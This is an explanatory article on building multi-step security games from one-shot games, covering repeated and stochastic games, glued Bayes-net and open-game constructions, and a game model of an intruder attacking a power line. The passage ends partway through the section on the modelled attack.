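# Building multi-step security games from one-shot games: state, memory and multi-stage attacks

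## What changes when a one-shot security game is played again and again?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It is applied to security in security games, where a defender has more things to protect than guards to protect them with, and an attacker chooses a target to attack. Each player chooses a move from a fixed list, and the pair of moves gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how good the result is for that player. In a one-shot game, both players move once and the game ends.

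Many attacks take more than one move. Researchers model them by repeating a one-shot game between the same players. The repeated game can differ greatly from the one-shot game, or it can be the same game played several times, with neither side gaining anything from the repetition. How much the games differ depends on what carries over from one round to the next.

### A single round

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes each target with four numbers: the defender's payoffs if the attacker hits it while it is guarded and while it is unguarded, and the attacker's payoffs in the same two cases. The paper assumes only that guarding an attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

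Take two targets, A and B, and a single guard. The attacker gains 2 by hitting an unguarded A, 1 by hitting an unguarded B, and nothing at a guarded target. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, which makes the game zero-sum. The attacker's gains are then:

| | Attacker hits A | Attacker hits B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards B | 2 | 0 |

The defender loses 1 if the guard always stands at A, because B is left open, and loses 2 if the guard always stands at B. The defender does better with a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each move. Suppose the guard goes to A with probability p. An attack on A succeeds when the guard is away, so it earns 2(1 − p) on average. An attack on B succeeds when the guard is at A, so it earns p on average. The attacker's best response, meaning the move that earns the most against the other player's strategy,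 is the target with the higher average. The defender makes that higher average as small as possible by setting the two equal, so 2(1 − p) = p and p = 2/3. The attacker then expects 2/3 from either target.

The attacker's odds come from the same kind of calculation. If the attacker hits A with probability q, a guard at A lets through only the attacks on B, and the defender loses 1 − q on average. A guard at B lets through only the attacks on A, and the defender loses 2q on average. These are equal at q = 1/3, where the average loss is again 2/3. The attacker goes for the richer target only one time in three because the guard is usually there.

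These odds form a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. The value of the game is 2/3. Whatever the other player does, the attacker can secure at least that much on average, and the defender can hold the attacker to no more than that.

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender moves first by committing to the odds of guarding each target. The attacker watches, works out the odds and then strikes, knowing how often the guard stands at each target but not where the guard will be that night. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, point out that an attacker who knows the odds does not need to randomise, because attacking some single target is always a best response. Practitioners adopted this model. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program of this kind, ARMOR, to randomise road checkpoints in 2007, and the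 US Federal Air Marshals followed in 2009 with a program for scheduling marshals on flights.

A player who commits first can do much better than one who moves at the same time as the opponent. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small example, not itself about security, in which the first player (the leader) chooses a or b and the second (the follower) chooses c or d. If the follower chooses c, the leader gets 1 from a and 0 from b; if the follower chooses d, the leader gets 3 from a and 2 from b. Move a is better for the leader either way, so when both move at once the leader plays a, the follower responds with c, and the leader gets 1. Now suppose the leader publicly commits to playing a and b with equal probability. The follower is then indifferent between c and d. The usual convention breaks the tie in the leader's favour, so the follower chooses d and the leader averages 2.5. The convention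 is reasonable because playing b very slightly more often would make d strictly better for the follower and barely lower the leader's average. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a leader who can commit to probabilities never does worse in equilibrium than in the simultaneous game.

In a zero-sum game, committing first gives the defender no advantage. The defender's best strategy and the game's value are the same as when both players move simultaneously, so the value of the two-target game is 2/3 whether or not the attacker has been watching. Korzhyk and colleagues extended part of this result to games that aren't zero-sum. They showed that the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game whenever a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. The airport checkpoints satisfy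 this condition, but the air marshals don't, because a marshal has to fly a complete tour.

### Ten rounds with nothing carried over

Suppose the same attacker and defender play the same one-shot game on each of ten nights. The one-shot game is the stage game, the full sequence is a repeated game, and its length, here ten, is the horizon. The history is the record of every move so far. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, defines a strategy for a repeated game as a rule that picks a move, or assigns probabilities to the possible moves, after each possible history.

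If each side has two moves, a player has 32 deterministic rules for two nights. For ten nights, a rule must have a move for each of 349,525 possible histories, so there are 2^349,525 rules. One might expect a clever attacker to find one that gains more than ten separate attacks would.

Backward induction, which means solving the last round first and working towards the start, shows that repeating this game gives neither player a reason to change strategy. On the tenth night no future remains, so the players face the one-shot game, and its value is 2/3 whatever happened before. Both players know this on the ninth night, when the attacker's total from then on is that night's gain plus 2/3. Every entry in the table therefore rises by 2/3, and the zeros become 2/3, the 1 becomes 5/3 and the 2 becomes 8/3. Adding the same amount to every entry doesn't change how the moves compare, so the odds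 stay at 2/3 and 1/3, and the value with two nights to go is 4/3. The same step works on the eighth night with 4/3 in place of 2/3, and so on back to the first night, where the value is ten times 2/3, or about 6.67.

A game with no known last night needs a different, shorter argument. A defender who randomizes afresh every night at odds of 2/3 limits the attacker's expected payoff to at most 2/3 a night, and the attacker can guarantee at least that much by randomizing afresh at odds of 1/3. Sorin therefore calls the zero-sum case "trivial". Modellers usually handle an open horizon by discounting, which means multiplying the payoff of each later round by another factor δ, between 0 and 1. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* treats δ as the chance of another round, so the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. With δ = 0.9, the players expect ten nights, and the attacker's expected total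 is again 6.67.

The guard needs to make a fresh random choice each night. If he instead followed a fixed cycle of two nights at A and one at B, he would still spend two-thirds of his time at A, but an attacker who noticed the cycle could hit B twice and A once. The attacker would then collect 4 every three nights, double the value of the game over that period. Repetition doesn't help an attacker against a defender who plays well, but it lets him learn and exploit a predictable pattern.

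### Where repetition alone does matter

Outside zero-sum games, the players' interests partly overlap, so expecting to meet again can change what they do now. *Repeated Games* gives the example of two building firms bidding for city contracts. If both bid high, each earns 3. If one undercuts the other, it earns 5 and its rival earns nothing. If both bid low, each earns 1. Bidding low pays more whatever the rival does, so the only one-shot equilibrium leaves both with 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and repeating it for a fixed number of rounds does not change the outcome. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) solves the twice-played version by backward induction and finds the bad outcome in both rounds.

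The firms can do better when they don't know which contract will be the last. Each can bid high until the other undercuts, then bid low from then on. If δ is the chance of another contract after each one, a firm that undercuts at once gets 5 and then 1 per contract, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). A firm that keeps bidding high expects 3/(1 − δ), which is at least as much when δ is 1/2 or more. An even chance of another contract is therefore enough to sustain high bids.

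The general result, called the folk theorem, is that if the players care enough about the future, an open-ended game has equilibria that yield a wide range of average payoffs. Any pair of payoffs can be reached, or approached as closely as desired, if some mixture of the players' moves would produce it and it gives each player more than the other could hold them to. These equilibria are possible because each player can answer a departure from the expected play with lasting punishment.

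Repetition can't make both players better off in the two-target game. The defender can limit the attacker's gain to 2/3, and the attacker can make the defender lose at least 2/3. Since gains and losses cancel, no outcome improves on these values for both. But Korzhyk and colleagues note that deployed security games are not zero-sum, since an attacker may care about the cost of an attack or its propaganda value, which can mean little to the defender. The folk theorem could therefore in principle apply to them.

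The folk theorem is of limited use in security games. Its standard version assumes that all players see what everyone did, but an intruder who hides his moves is hard to punish for them. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) extends this version to players who observe each other imperfectly. Even with perfect observation, the theorem permits so many outcomes that it predicts very little. Sorin describes the set of equilibrium payoffs as seemingly too large.

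### What can link one step to the next

In Sorin's repeated games, the stage game stays the same and the players know what it is, so only the history passes from one round to the next. Real security problems often break both conditions, and it helps to distinguish the links between rounds that result.

The system itself may change. Suppose a break-in at B on Monday gives the attacker a key to A. Tuesday's table then has different numbers, and a defender who ignores the difference will set the wrong odds. Game theorists call this a stochastic game when the probability of each change depends on the players' moves. The backward induction above fails here because it added the same 2/3 to every entry, and the amounts differ from entry to entry if tonight's moves affect tomorrow's prospects.

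Players' memory can also link one round to the next, even when the system itself doesn't change. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) studies defenders who keep shifting their protection. Each player's odds of choosing a given move depend only on the two moves of the previous round. In *When Security Games Go Green*, Fang, Stone and Tambe (2015) give an example with a ranger and poachers. The ranger can guard one of two equally important areas each day, has chosen between them at random for a year, and catches half the snares. The poachers revise their plans every two weeks, based on the ranger behaviour they last observed. The ranger now guards only the first area for two weeks and still catches half the snares, because the poachers continue to spread them evenly. The poachers then move all their snares to the second area, just as the ranger switches to it and catches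 them all. The ranger's average over the four weeks is 75%. This doesn't contradict the zero-sum result, because the poachers are responding to outdated information, which the ranger knows, rather than playing an equilibrium strategy. Fang and colleagues add that the poachers would presumably adapt again.

Players can also learn over repeated rounds, meaning that they improve their estimates of something that was true all along. In the two-target game, a defender could remember all ten nights perfectly and learn nothing, because the game has no unknowns. A real defender may not know what the attacker values or how many targets he can hit at once. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who must choose odds before knowing how many attackers there are, what type each one is and how many targets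 each will strike. In one version, the defender finds out at the end of each round. In a harder version, she sees only the combined result and must use that to choose her next odds.

### Why modellers left the one-shot game

Researchers moved beyond one-shot security games partly because some attackers return. Fang and colleagues extended the one-shot Stackelberg model because poachers and illegal fishers attack repeatedly and frequently. They observe that people who attack so often spend little effort watching the guards before each attempt, which weakens the assumption that the attacker knows the defender's current odds of guarding each target.

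Other attackers use early moves to prepare for later ones. Chen and colleagues cite attackers who can disable more servers as they accumulate compromised machines, and intruders who first probe one part of a network and later strike several critical points at once. A single-move model cannot represent this preparation.

Attackers also change course during an attack. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, model an intruder who tries one security control after another and sees which attempts fail. In their worked example, he fails twice at one control, then gets through another on the second try. He goes back to the first control and gets locked out of it, but still reaches the target along the route he had already opened. An attacker who had to pick one path at the start couldn't switch between controls this way.

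Lee, Wolpert and colleagues (2012) extended their one-shot framework in *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that in most real situations the outcome depends on a series of decisions by each player. Their example was a cyber attack on a power grid. Backhaus, Bent and colleagues (2013) developed this example further in *Cyber-Physical Security*, using a many-step model because a sophisticated attacker may spread a strategy over many decisions. In their model, an intruder controls a generator on a local power line while the grid operator, who cannot be sure that an intruder exists, adjusts the voltage at the substation. The operator can move the voltage by only one notch a minute, so each minute's choice starts from the voltage left by the previous one.

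## How are one-shot games joined, and what is passed from one step to the next?

Lee and colleagues model a grid in which each minute starts from the voltage at the end of the previous one. They represent one minute of play as a network of variables and join copies of this network end to end. Within each copy, the players move once, as in a one-shot game. Certain values pass from each copy to the next, linking the copies into a single long game.

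### A one-shot game drawn as a network

The drawing starts as a Bayes net, a standard way to show how random quantities depend on each other. Each quantity is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. Each node has a table of probabilities, with one row for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The arrows never form a loop, so a computer can generate a complete outcome by sampling a value for each node after the nodes that point to it.

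A semi Bayes net leaves some of those tables blank. The blank nodes are the players' moves, or decision nodes. The others are chance nodes, and they cover everything whose odds the modeller can write down beforehand, such as customers' demand for power or the response of an automatic controller. Adding payoffs turns the net into a semi network-form game, which Lee and colleagues define by five items:

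- G, a finite graph of nodes and arrows without loops
- X, the set of all complete outcomes, where an outcome gives every node a value
- u, a function that gives each player a payoff for each complete outcome
- R, an assignment that gives each player exactly one decision node and leaves the rest to chance
- π, the fixed odds at the chance nodes

The arrows into a decision node show what the player knows when he moves. The two-target game, with one guard and targets A and B, has two decision nodes and no arrows, because neither player sees the other's move. An arrow from the guard's node to the attacker's would mean that the attacker sees where the guard is posted before he strikes. In the grid model, the intruder's node receives only part of the system state, so he can't distinguish two states that look the same from the generator he controls.

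The drawing leaves open how the players choose, so filling in the blank tables requires a solution concept, a rule that predicts behaviour from the payoffs. Lee and colleagues use level-k reasoning, in which each player best-responds to an opponent who thinks one level less deeply. They point out that Nash equilibrium could also be used to fill in the tables, though it might take too much computation to be practical.

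### The base, the kernel and the glue

A chain needs two kinds of net. The base net holds what the players know at the start. In it, each player makes their only real choice of the game by picking a policy, a fixed rule that maps memory to a move or to a probability for each move. The kernel net describes one time step. It contains the change in the system, what each player observes and remembers, and the move that the player's policy then produces.

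Some nodes in the kernel have no incoming arrows because their values come from the step before. "Gluing" merges each of them with a node in the earlier net that has the same set of possible values. For example, the voltage at the end of the first minute becomes the voltage at the start of the second. The modeller glues one kernel to the base, another to the result, and so on T times. Lee and colleagues used 100 steps in their simulations. Each player also has a reward function that scores every time step separately. A player's total is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted.

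Backhaus and colleagues list the system state, the moves and the memories as what passes from one step to the next. The policies chosen in the base net also carry over.

| Passed on | Who sees it | What the next step does with it |
|---|---|---|
| System state S | Each player sees a part, perhaps with noise | It sets the new observations and limits how the system can change |
| Moves D | Each player knows his own | They change the system state, and each enters its owner's memory |
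| Memories M | The owner only | Each player's next move depends on his memory |
| Policies | The owner only | They turn memory into moves and never change |

In the grid model, a memory consists of the player's current observation, his last move and one number that summarises earlier events. Backhaus and colleagues keep the memories outside S to show that the opponent cannot observe them. Each player's observation comes from S, so the opponent could observe anything stored there. A memory in its own node has arrows only to its owner's move and its owner's next memory, so the opponent can infer something about it only from how the resulting moves affect the system. A modeller could build the same game with one large state and observations that leave out the other player's memory, but separate nodes show in the diagram that each memory is private and make it harder to expose one by mistake.

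One node in the 2013 model appears only once in the whole chain. It is 1 if an attacker exists, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. If it is 0, the attacker's decision nodes do nothing and the generator keeps its setting. The node's value stays the same throughout the run, so the operator can accumulate evidence about whether an attacker exists. If the node were redrawn every minute, an attacker would come and go at random, and odd readings in minute 10 would be no evidence that one was there in minute 11.

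### The probability of a whole run

In any Bayes net, the probability of a complete outcome is the product of the odds at each node, given the values of the nodes that point to it. For the glued chain, this product breaks into identical blocks, one per step. Let s be the system state, d and a the moves of the defender and the attacker, x and y their observations, m and n their memories, σ and τ their policies, and e the answer to whether an attacker exists. Then

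P(run) = P(e) · P(start) · ∏ᵢ (state · observation · memory · policy), for i = 1 to T,

where the four parts of step i are:

- state: P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, dᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁)
- observation: P(xᵢ | sᵢ) · P(yᵢ | sᵢ)
- memory: P(mᵢ | mᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, dᵢ₋₁) · P(nᵢ | nᵢ₋₁, yᵢ, aᵢ₋₁)
- policy: σ(dᵢ | mᵢ) · τ(aᵢ | nᵢ, e)

As a small example, suppose that in the two-target game a successful break-in at B leaves no trace but gives the attacker a key that opens A even when the guard stands there. The system state is whether the attacker has the key, which he knows and the guard doesn't. The guard remembers only where he stood last night, and his policy is to return to the same target with probability 3/4. The attacker tosses a coin to pick a target until he has the key, and then always hits A.

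In one example run, the attacker starts without the key and the guard stood at A the night before. On the first night the guard stays at A (probability 3/4) and the attacker hits B (1/2), which gets him the key. On the second night the guard moves to B (1/4) and the attacker uses the key at A (1). The state changes, observations and memory updates are all certain here, so they contribute factors of 1, and the run has probability 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/32.

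Predicting the next system state requires both the current system state and the guard's memory. An attacker without a key gets one tonight with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 if the guard stood at A last night, and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 if the guard stood at B. Older information would not improve the prediction. The state and memory together therefore form a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next pair depend only on the present pair.

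The same holds for the general model once the policies are fixed. The players' current memories determine the probabilities of their moves. The moves and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, which determines the probabilities of the next observations. Each player then updates their memory using their own move and the new observation. So the triple (s, m, n) at one step determines the probabilities of the triple at the next, regardless of earlier history. In the example, the attacker's memory is the same as the state, which leaves four combinations to track. Starting again with no key and the guard last seen at A, the attacker has the key with probability 3/8 after one night and 35/64 after two.

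This holds under two conditions. First, the memory must contain everything that its own update needs. Lee and colleagues computed their summary number from the last several steps, so their memory also had to carry the readings from those steps, which they left out of their diagram for simplicity. Backhaus and colleagues used a fading sum, which needs only its previous value and the latest change. Second, e, the answer to whether there is an attacker, must be known or included in the chain. The game is a different Markov chain depending on e, and someone who doesn't know which chain is running should revise the probability of an attacker after each unusual reading. Because the two cases can be separated, the results of a fixed defender policy at p = 0 and p = 1 give its average result at any p in between.

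In a standard stochastic game, the chain doesn't need to include the players' memories. Both players can base their moves on the current state, and if they use stationary strategies, which depend only on that state, the state alone follows a Markov chain, as *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) sets out. For the simpler case of one decision-maker, *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the step by copying the state, drawing a move from the policy on one copy, and feeding the move and the other copy into the rule for the next state. Lee and colleagues' game has the same structure with two policies, each of which takes its player's memory as input instead of the state.

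### Unrolling the game instead

A modeller could also skip the kernel and draw the entire game as one large net, with a new decision node for each player at every step. Two players and 100 steps make 200 decision nodes. This design breaks the rule that each player controls one node, unless the modeller treats a player's past and future selves as different players with the same payoffs.

The larger obstacle is computing time. For the method Lee and colleagues had used for one-shot games, running time grows as the number of decision nodes to the power k, where k is the level of reasoning. At level 2, a hundred times as many nodes means roughly ten thousand times as much work. They judged the method too slow for games of more than a few time steps.

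Backhaus and colleagues count the defender's options. At each step he can raise the voltage, lower it or leave it unchanged, so N steps allow 3^N sequences of moves. Ten steps give 59,049 sequences, and 100 steps give about 5 × 10^47. These counts include only plans fixed in advance, and there are far more plans that react to observations.

Choosing one policy at the start makes the number of options independent of N. A defender who can distinguish ten different memories has 3^10 deterministic policies, again 59,049, whether the game lasts ten minutes or a thousand. The number of policies does, however, grow exponentially with the number of memories he can distinguish. Backhaus and colleagues report that the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of players and observations but depends much less on the size of the power system.

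A fixed policy also limits how the players can behave. The policy doesn't take the time step as an input, so a player with the same memory in minute 3 and minute 98 must choose each action with the same probability both times. He can't take a risk just because the game is about to end, unless the modeller adds a clock to his memory. Lee and colleagues accept this restriction because it helps make the model computable. The restriction suits an operator on a long shift better than an intruder who knows when he will be cut off.

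### Joining games by algebra

In *Compositional Game Theory*, Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) set out to build large economic models from small ones, as programmers build software from functions. Their basic unit is the open game, which is designed to connect to other games. Each open game takes in an observation and outputs a move, while payoffs pass in the opposite direction, from later games back to earlier ones.

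An open game has four parts: a set of strategies, a play function, a coplay function and a best-response function. The play function turns a strategy and an observation into a move. The coplay function computes the payoff the game passes back to whatever came before it. The best-response function identifies the strategies that are optimal in a given context, which consists of what has already happened and a function k that assigns a payoff to each possible move. The function k represents the whole future, however complicated.

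To play game G and then game H, the moves of G become the observations of H. The players in G then face a new payoff function k′. If G ends in move y and H uses strategy τ, then

k′(y) = C(τ, y, k(P(τ, y))),

where P and C are the play and coplay functions of H. In words, H responds to y, the outside world assigns a payoff to that response, and H's coplay function converts the payoff into the one that G receives. The players in G can therefore choose well without knowing anything else about H.

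*A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2017) identifies a problem with repeating a game by this operation. A strategy for the joined game is a pair, one strategy for G and one for H. If H is a second copy of the same one-shot game, its strategies can't depend on what happened in the first game. In the two-target game, the guard would therefore have only four plans for two nights: AA, AB, BA and BB.

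They therefore added a conditioning operator, written Y → H, which replaces each strategy of H with a list of strategies, one for every outcome in the set Y. The first night of the two-target game has four outcomes, so the guard now has 2 × 2^4 = 32 plans, which are all the deterministic rules for two nights. An equilibrium of the conditioned game must be an equilibrium of H after every outcome in Y, including outcomes the players never expect to reach. This requirement, called subgame perfection, rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

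For an endless game there is no last round from which to work backwards. Ghani and colleagues define it by an equation:

G∞ ≅ (Y → G∞) ∘ G

The symbol ∘ means that the game on its right is played first. Playing G forever is the same as playing G once and then playing it forever, and the later play can depend on the first outcome. A strategy for the repeated game maps each finite list of past moves to a strategy for the next round.

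A similar equation defines the equilibria. A strategy is in the equilibrium set if its first-round part is an equilibrium given the play that follows, and if, after every possible first outcome, the rest of the strategy is also in the set. This definition refers to the set itself, and more than one set satisfies it. The empty set does, for example, because no strategy can qualify if no continuation does. The paper therefore uses the largest set that satisfies the definition, the greatest fixed point.

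This definition tests one round at a time, so it can accept a bad strategy. Suppose a single player earns 1 if he chooses B in every round forever, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A passes the test because changing any one round still earns him nothing, yet he would gain by changing all of them. Discounted payoffs exclude such cases because very distant rounds hardly affect the total, so if any change of plan is profitable, then changing some single round is too. Ghani and colleagues allowed every kind of payoff, discounted or not, and left the definition's exact relation to subgame perfection for later work.

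### Open games with a passed state

The 2017 paper covers only games without a state, where only the record of moves links the rounds. Its construction can describe ten nights of the two-target game, but it cannot represent the key. Ghani and colleagues expected adding a state to be straightforward if all the rounds shared the same set of states.

In *Markov games*, an online discussion (Bakirtzis and Hedges, 2020), Hedges outlined the missing piece, an open game that takes in a state and outputs the next one. Each player's strategy is a rule from states to moves. In the backward direction, the game receives each player's continuation value, which is the total payoff the player can expect from the next step onward. It multiplies this value by the discount factor and adds the current payoff. Joining infinitely many copies of the game produces the full discounted sum. Hedges said at the time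 that most of the theory had not been worked out and that he had written the construction down only as a computer program.

The program dated from 2019. *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2022) reports that Hedges and Wolfram Barfuss used it to reproduce a stochastic game about emissions cuts and climate collapse, and checked it against Barfuss's own code. Random changes of state had been the obstacle in the theory until *Bayesian open games* (2019) supplied a way to handle them.

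The 2022 paper works the construction out for a single decision-maker. Each copy of the step carries the state x forward and the value back. If V is the current estimate of the continuation value, adding one more step in front gives a better estimate:

V′(x) = U(x, π(x)) + βV(f(x, π(x)))

Here π is the policy, U the payoff of the current step, f the rule for the next state and β the discount factor. Applying the formula repeatedly converges to the true value of the policy. The formula is standard in dynamic programming, which solves long decision problems one step at a time. The paper adds a proof that the formula is an instance of joining pieces end to end. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) extends the approach to methods that learn from samples, and *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) lists several major learning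 algorithms that now fit the approach.

CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) describes two ways to find policies for several players, in a project on airline pricing. One is to fix a competitor's policy and compute the best response to it. This leaves a single decision-maker, a case with strong convergence guarantees. The other is to let both sides learn at once, which has few guarantees but usually worked well in the institute's experience. Lee and colleagues rely on the first option. A level-k player faces an opponent whose policy is already fixed, so the opponent can be treated as another chance node.

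Neither Hedges's sketch nor the 2022 paper gives the players private memories. In the sketch every player sees the current state, and the later paper explicitly leaves out partial observation. The glued Bayes net is therefore more complete for an intruder and an operator who see different parts of a grid. The algebra shows more explicitly how payoffs travel backwards, which the net leaves to the solution concept. Both work only in discrete steps. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto call continuous time a serious challenge for any method that joins pieces in sequence.

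### Equilibria do not simply join up

The equilibria of a long game built from stage games can't always be built from the equilibria of those stage games. Ghani and colleagues warn of this in both of their papers, citing the prisoner's dilemma, where endless repetition can sustain cooperation, as it did for the two building firms.

Playing the stage equilibrium in every round is always an equilibrium of a repeated game, but it may not be when state passes from one round to the next. Suppose the two-target game with the key is played over two nights. On the second night the attacker expects 2 if he has the key, because he can enter A wherever the guard stands, and 2/3 if he doesn't. A successful break-in at B on the first night gives him the key, so it is worth 1 + 2 = 3 over the two nights. If the guard stands at A with probability p on the first night, the attacker's expected total is 2/3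 + 2(1 − p) from hitting A first and 2/3 + (7/3)p from hitting B first. These are equal at p = 6/13, so the guard should spend slightly more than half of his first nights at B, the target that looks less valuable. If he keeps to the one-shot odds of 2/3 at A, an attacker who goes for the key can expect about 2.22 over the two nights, compared with 1.74 when p = 6/13.

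## What happened when the method was applied to an attacked power grid?

Lee and colleagues tested their chain of one-minute games on a single local power line with three nodes, and Backhaus and colleagues reused the same line a year later. Node 1 is the substation, where a transformer sets the voltage V1. Node 2 represents the ordinary customers along the line, and node 3 is a fairly large generator near its far end. The operator normally controls both V1 and the generator, but the intruder has taken over one of the generator's settings, its reactive power q3. Reactive power flows back and forth along an alternating-current line without doing net work, but adding more at one point raises the voltage nearby.

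### The circuit and the players' goals

All voltages are fractions of the intended level, so the ideal is 1. The operator can change V1 by one notch, or 0.02, each minute, within a range of 0.90 to 1.10. The intruder picks q3 from eleven evenly spaced settings between a negative limit and a positive limit of the same size. He can move q3 from one end of that range to the other in one minute, while the operator may need several minutes to undo the effect.

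The line loses voltage in proportion to the power it carries. Lee and colleagues use a linear approximation in which each of the two stretches of line has a coefficient of 0.03 for both real and reactive power. Customers draw real power p2 and half as much reactive power, and the generator supplies real power p3. This gives

V2 = V1 − 0.045 p2 + 0.03 p3 + 0.03 q3

V3 = V2 + 0.03 p3 + 0.03 q3

With a load of 1.4 and generation of 1, these become

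V2 = V1 − 0.033 + 0.03 q3

V3 = V1 − 0.003 + 0.06 q3

In the 2012 simulations, the load varied randomly between 1.35 and 1.5 from minute to minute. This variation changes V2 by less than 0.007, about a third of a notch.

The two reward functions, scored every minute, are

- operator: −((V2 − 1)/0.05)² − ((V3 − 1)/0.05)²
- intruder: 1 if V2 is below 0.95 or above 1.05, and 0 otherwise

The intruder wants to damage customers' equipment at node 2, and small deviations do no damage. The operator loses something for every deviation and also cares about V3, so the game is not zero-sum. For example, if the intruder pushes V3 to 1.09 while V2 stays at 1.02, the operator loses a good deal and the intruder gains nothing.

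### What each side sees and remembers

The operator reads all three voltages and the real and reactive power leaving the substation, but not the generator's output. The intruder reads V2, V3 and the generator's real and reactive power, but not V1. Lee and colleagues consider V1 perhaps the most valuable thing he could know, because it shows how exposed the operator is.

If the readings were exact, the operator and the intruder could each soon work out what the other was hiding. The gap V3 − V2 equals 0.03(p3 + q3), so an operator who knows the generator's real output can work out q3. The intruder can solve the same equations for V1, and not knowing the load puts his answer off by less than half a notch. Backhaus and colleagues allow for readings that are noisy or give only a range, which would restore some uncertainty.

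Each player also remembers one number that summarises earlier minutes. The operator's number measures whether V3 follows V1, as it should when nobody interferes. Lee and colleagues average over a window of the latest m + 1 minutes:

M_D = (1/(m + 1)) · Σ sign(ΔV1) · sign(ΔV3)

Here Δ is the change from the previous minute, and sign is +1 for a rise, −1 for a fall and 0 for no change. If the operator taps V1 up or down every minute, M_D is 1 when V3 always moves in the same direction as V1 and −1 when it always moves in the opposite direction. A value of −1 suggests that somebody is making large changes at the generator.

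Backhaus and colleagues replaced this window with their fading sum:

M_D(i) = (1 − 1/n) · M_D(i − 1) + sign(ΔV1) · sign(ΔV3)

With n = 10, a tap from ten minutes ago counts about a third as much as a tap now. The paper describes the sum as tending to 1 on an undisturbed line, but in the printed formula the sum approaches n after a long run of agreeing changes. Dividing by n gives the intended scale.

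The intruder's number estimates how V1 has moved. He takes the change in V3, subtracts what he expects from his own change in q3, and counts the remainder in notches:

M_A = Σ sign(floor((ΔV3 − 0.03 Δq3)/0.02))

The floor function rounds down to a whole number. Each term should be +1 after a tap up, −1 after a tap down and 0 otherwise. The 2013 version fades in the same way as the operator's. The count is rough because rounding down turns any slight fall in V3 into a tap down. A change in q3 also moves V3 by 0.06 per unit in this circuit, not 0.03, so the intruder's own large changes to q3 can look like taps.

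Backhaus and colleagues point out a different drawback of the operator's number, which is that a minute without a tap adds nothing to it. An operator who holds V1 steady therefore learns nothing from this number about whether an attacker is present. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the defender disturb the system on purpose. The defender manages a fleet of small generators without knowing the layout of the lines, and the attacker may falsify readings or alter the generators' real and reactive power. The defender makes small secret changes to the output of some generators and checks whether the expected ripple appears in the voltage at others. If the ripple is missing or distorted, the defender revises its belief, meaning its probabilities over the possible types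 of attacker.

### Choosing policies one level at a time

The operator and the intruder each pick a single policy for the whole run, and each one's best choice depends on the other's. Level-k reasoning avoids this circular dependence by building policies in order. The modeller writes a fixed rule for each level-0 player. Each level-1 player then uses the best policy against a level-0 opponent, and each level-2 player uses the best policy against a level-1 opponent. These assumptions about the opponent can be wrong, since a level-1 operator may well meet an intruder who isn't level 0.

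Lee and colleagues chose this over equilibrium partly because it is more realistic. In an equilibrium, each player correctly predicts the other's policy, which is hard for two people who have never met in this situation. In experiments with human players, k is usually between 1 and 2. Lee and colleagues claim only that the model predicts overall behaviour well, not that people literally reason in these steps, and they concede that it would suit experienced opponents less. Such players should know roughly what to expect from each other, so they would play closer to equilibrium. In a one-shot model of smart-grid protection, Sanjab and Saad (2016), in *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, found that a defender also has less reason to depart from the Nash equilibrium when the attacker has a lot of computing ability.

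Computing time was the other reason, because fixing the opponent's policy leaves only one player's policy to find. The approach scales well, and *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2019) reviews later work that used it to simulate 180 aircraft pilots at once, all making decisions.

Finding that one policy is a job for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Lee and colleagues used a standard method called SARSA. The program keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from making move a when the player's observations and memory are o. After each step it corrects the estimate:

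Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + γ Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, o′ and a′ are the next situation and move, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Because Q(o′, a′) estimates the continuation value, a tap that loses a little now can still get a high estimate if it prevents a strike three minutes later.

The readings are continuous, so a table can't hold all the estimates. Lee and colleagues used a neural network instead. During training, the player usually makes the move with the highest estimate but occasionally makes a random one, less often as training goes on. The researchers trained the two level-1 players against the level-0 rules, then the two level-2 players against level 1, and repeated this for limits on q3 from 0.2 to 1.8.

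SARSA finds reasonable policies as long as a player's observations and memory contain nearly everything that affects what happens next. Backhaus and colleagues doubted that this was true of an operator who doesn't know whether there is an intruder, so they used a method that Tommi Jaakkola and colleagues had designed for partly hidden states. The method simulates many runs with the current policy to estimate Q, shifts some probability toward the moves with higher estimates, and repeats until the policy stops changing. It is guaranteed to reach only a local maximum, so a quite different policy might do better.

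### The attack that the modellers wrote

The level-0 operator is myopic, meaning he maximises only the current step's payoff. He chooses the tap change that brings the average of V2 and V3 closest to 1. Lee and colleagues thought this described a trained operator on a normal day reasonably well and was a better starting point than random moves.

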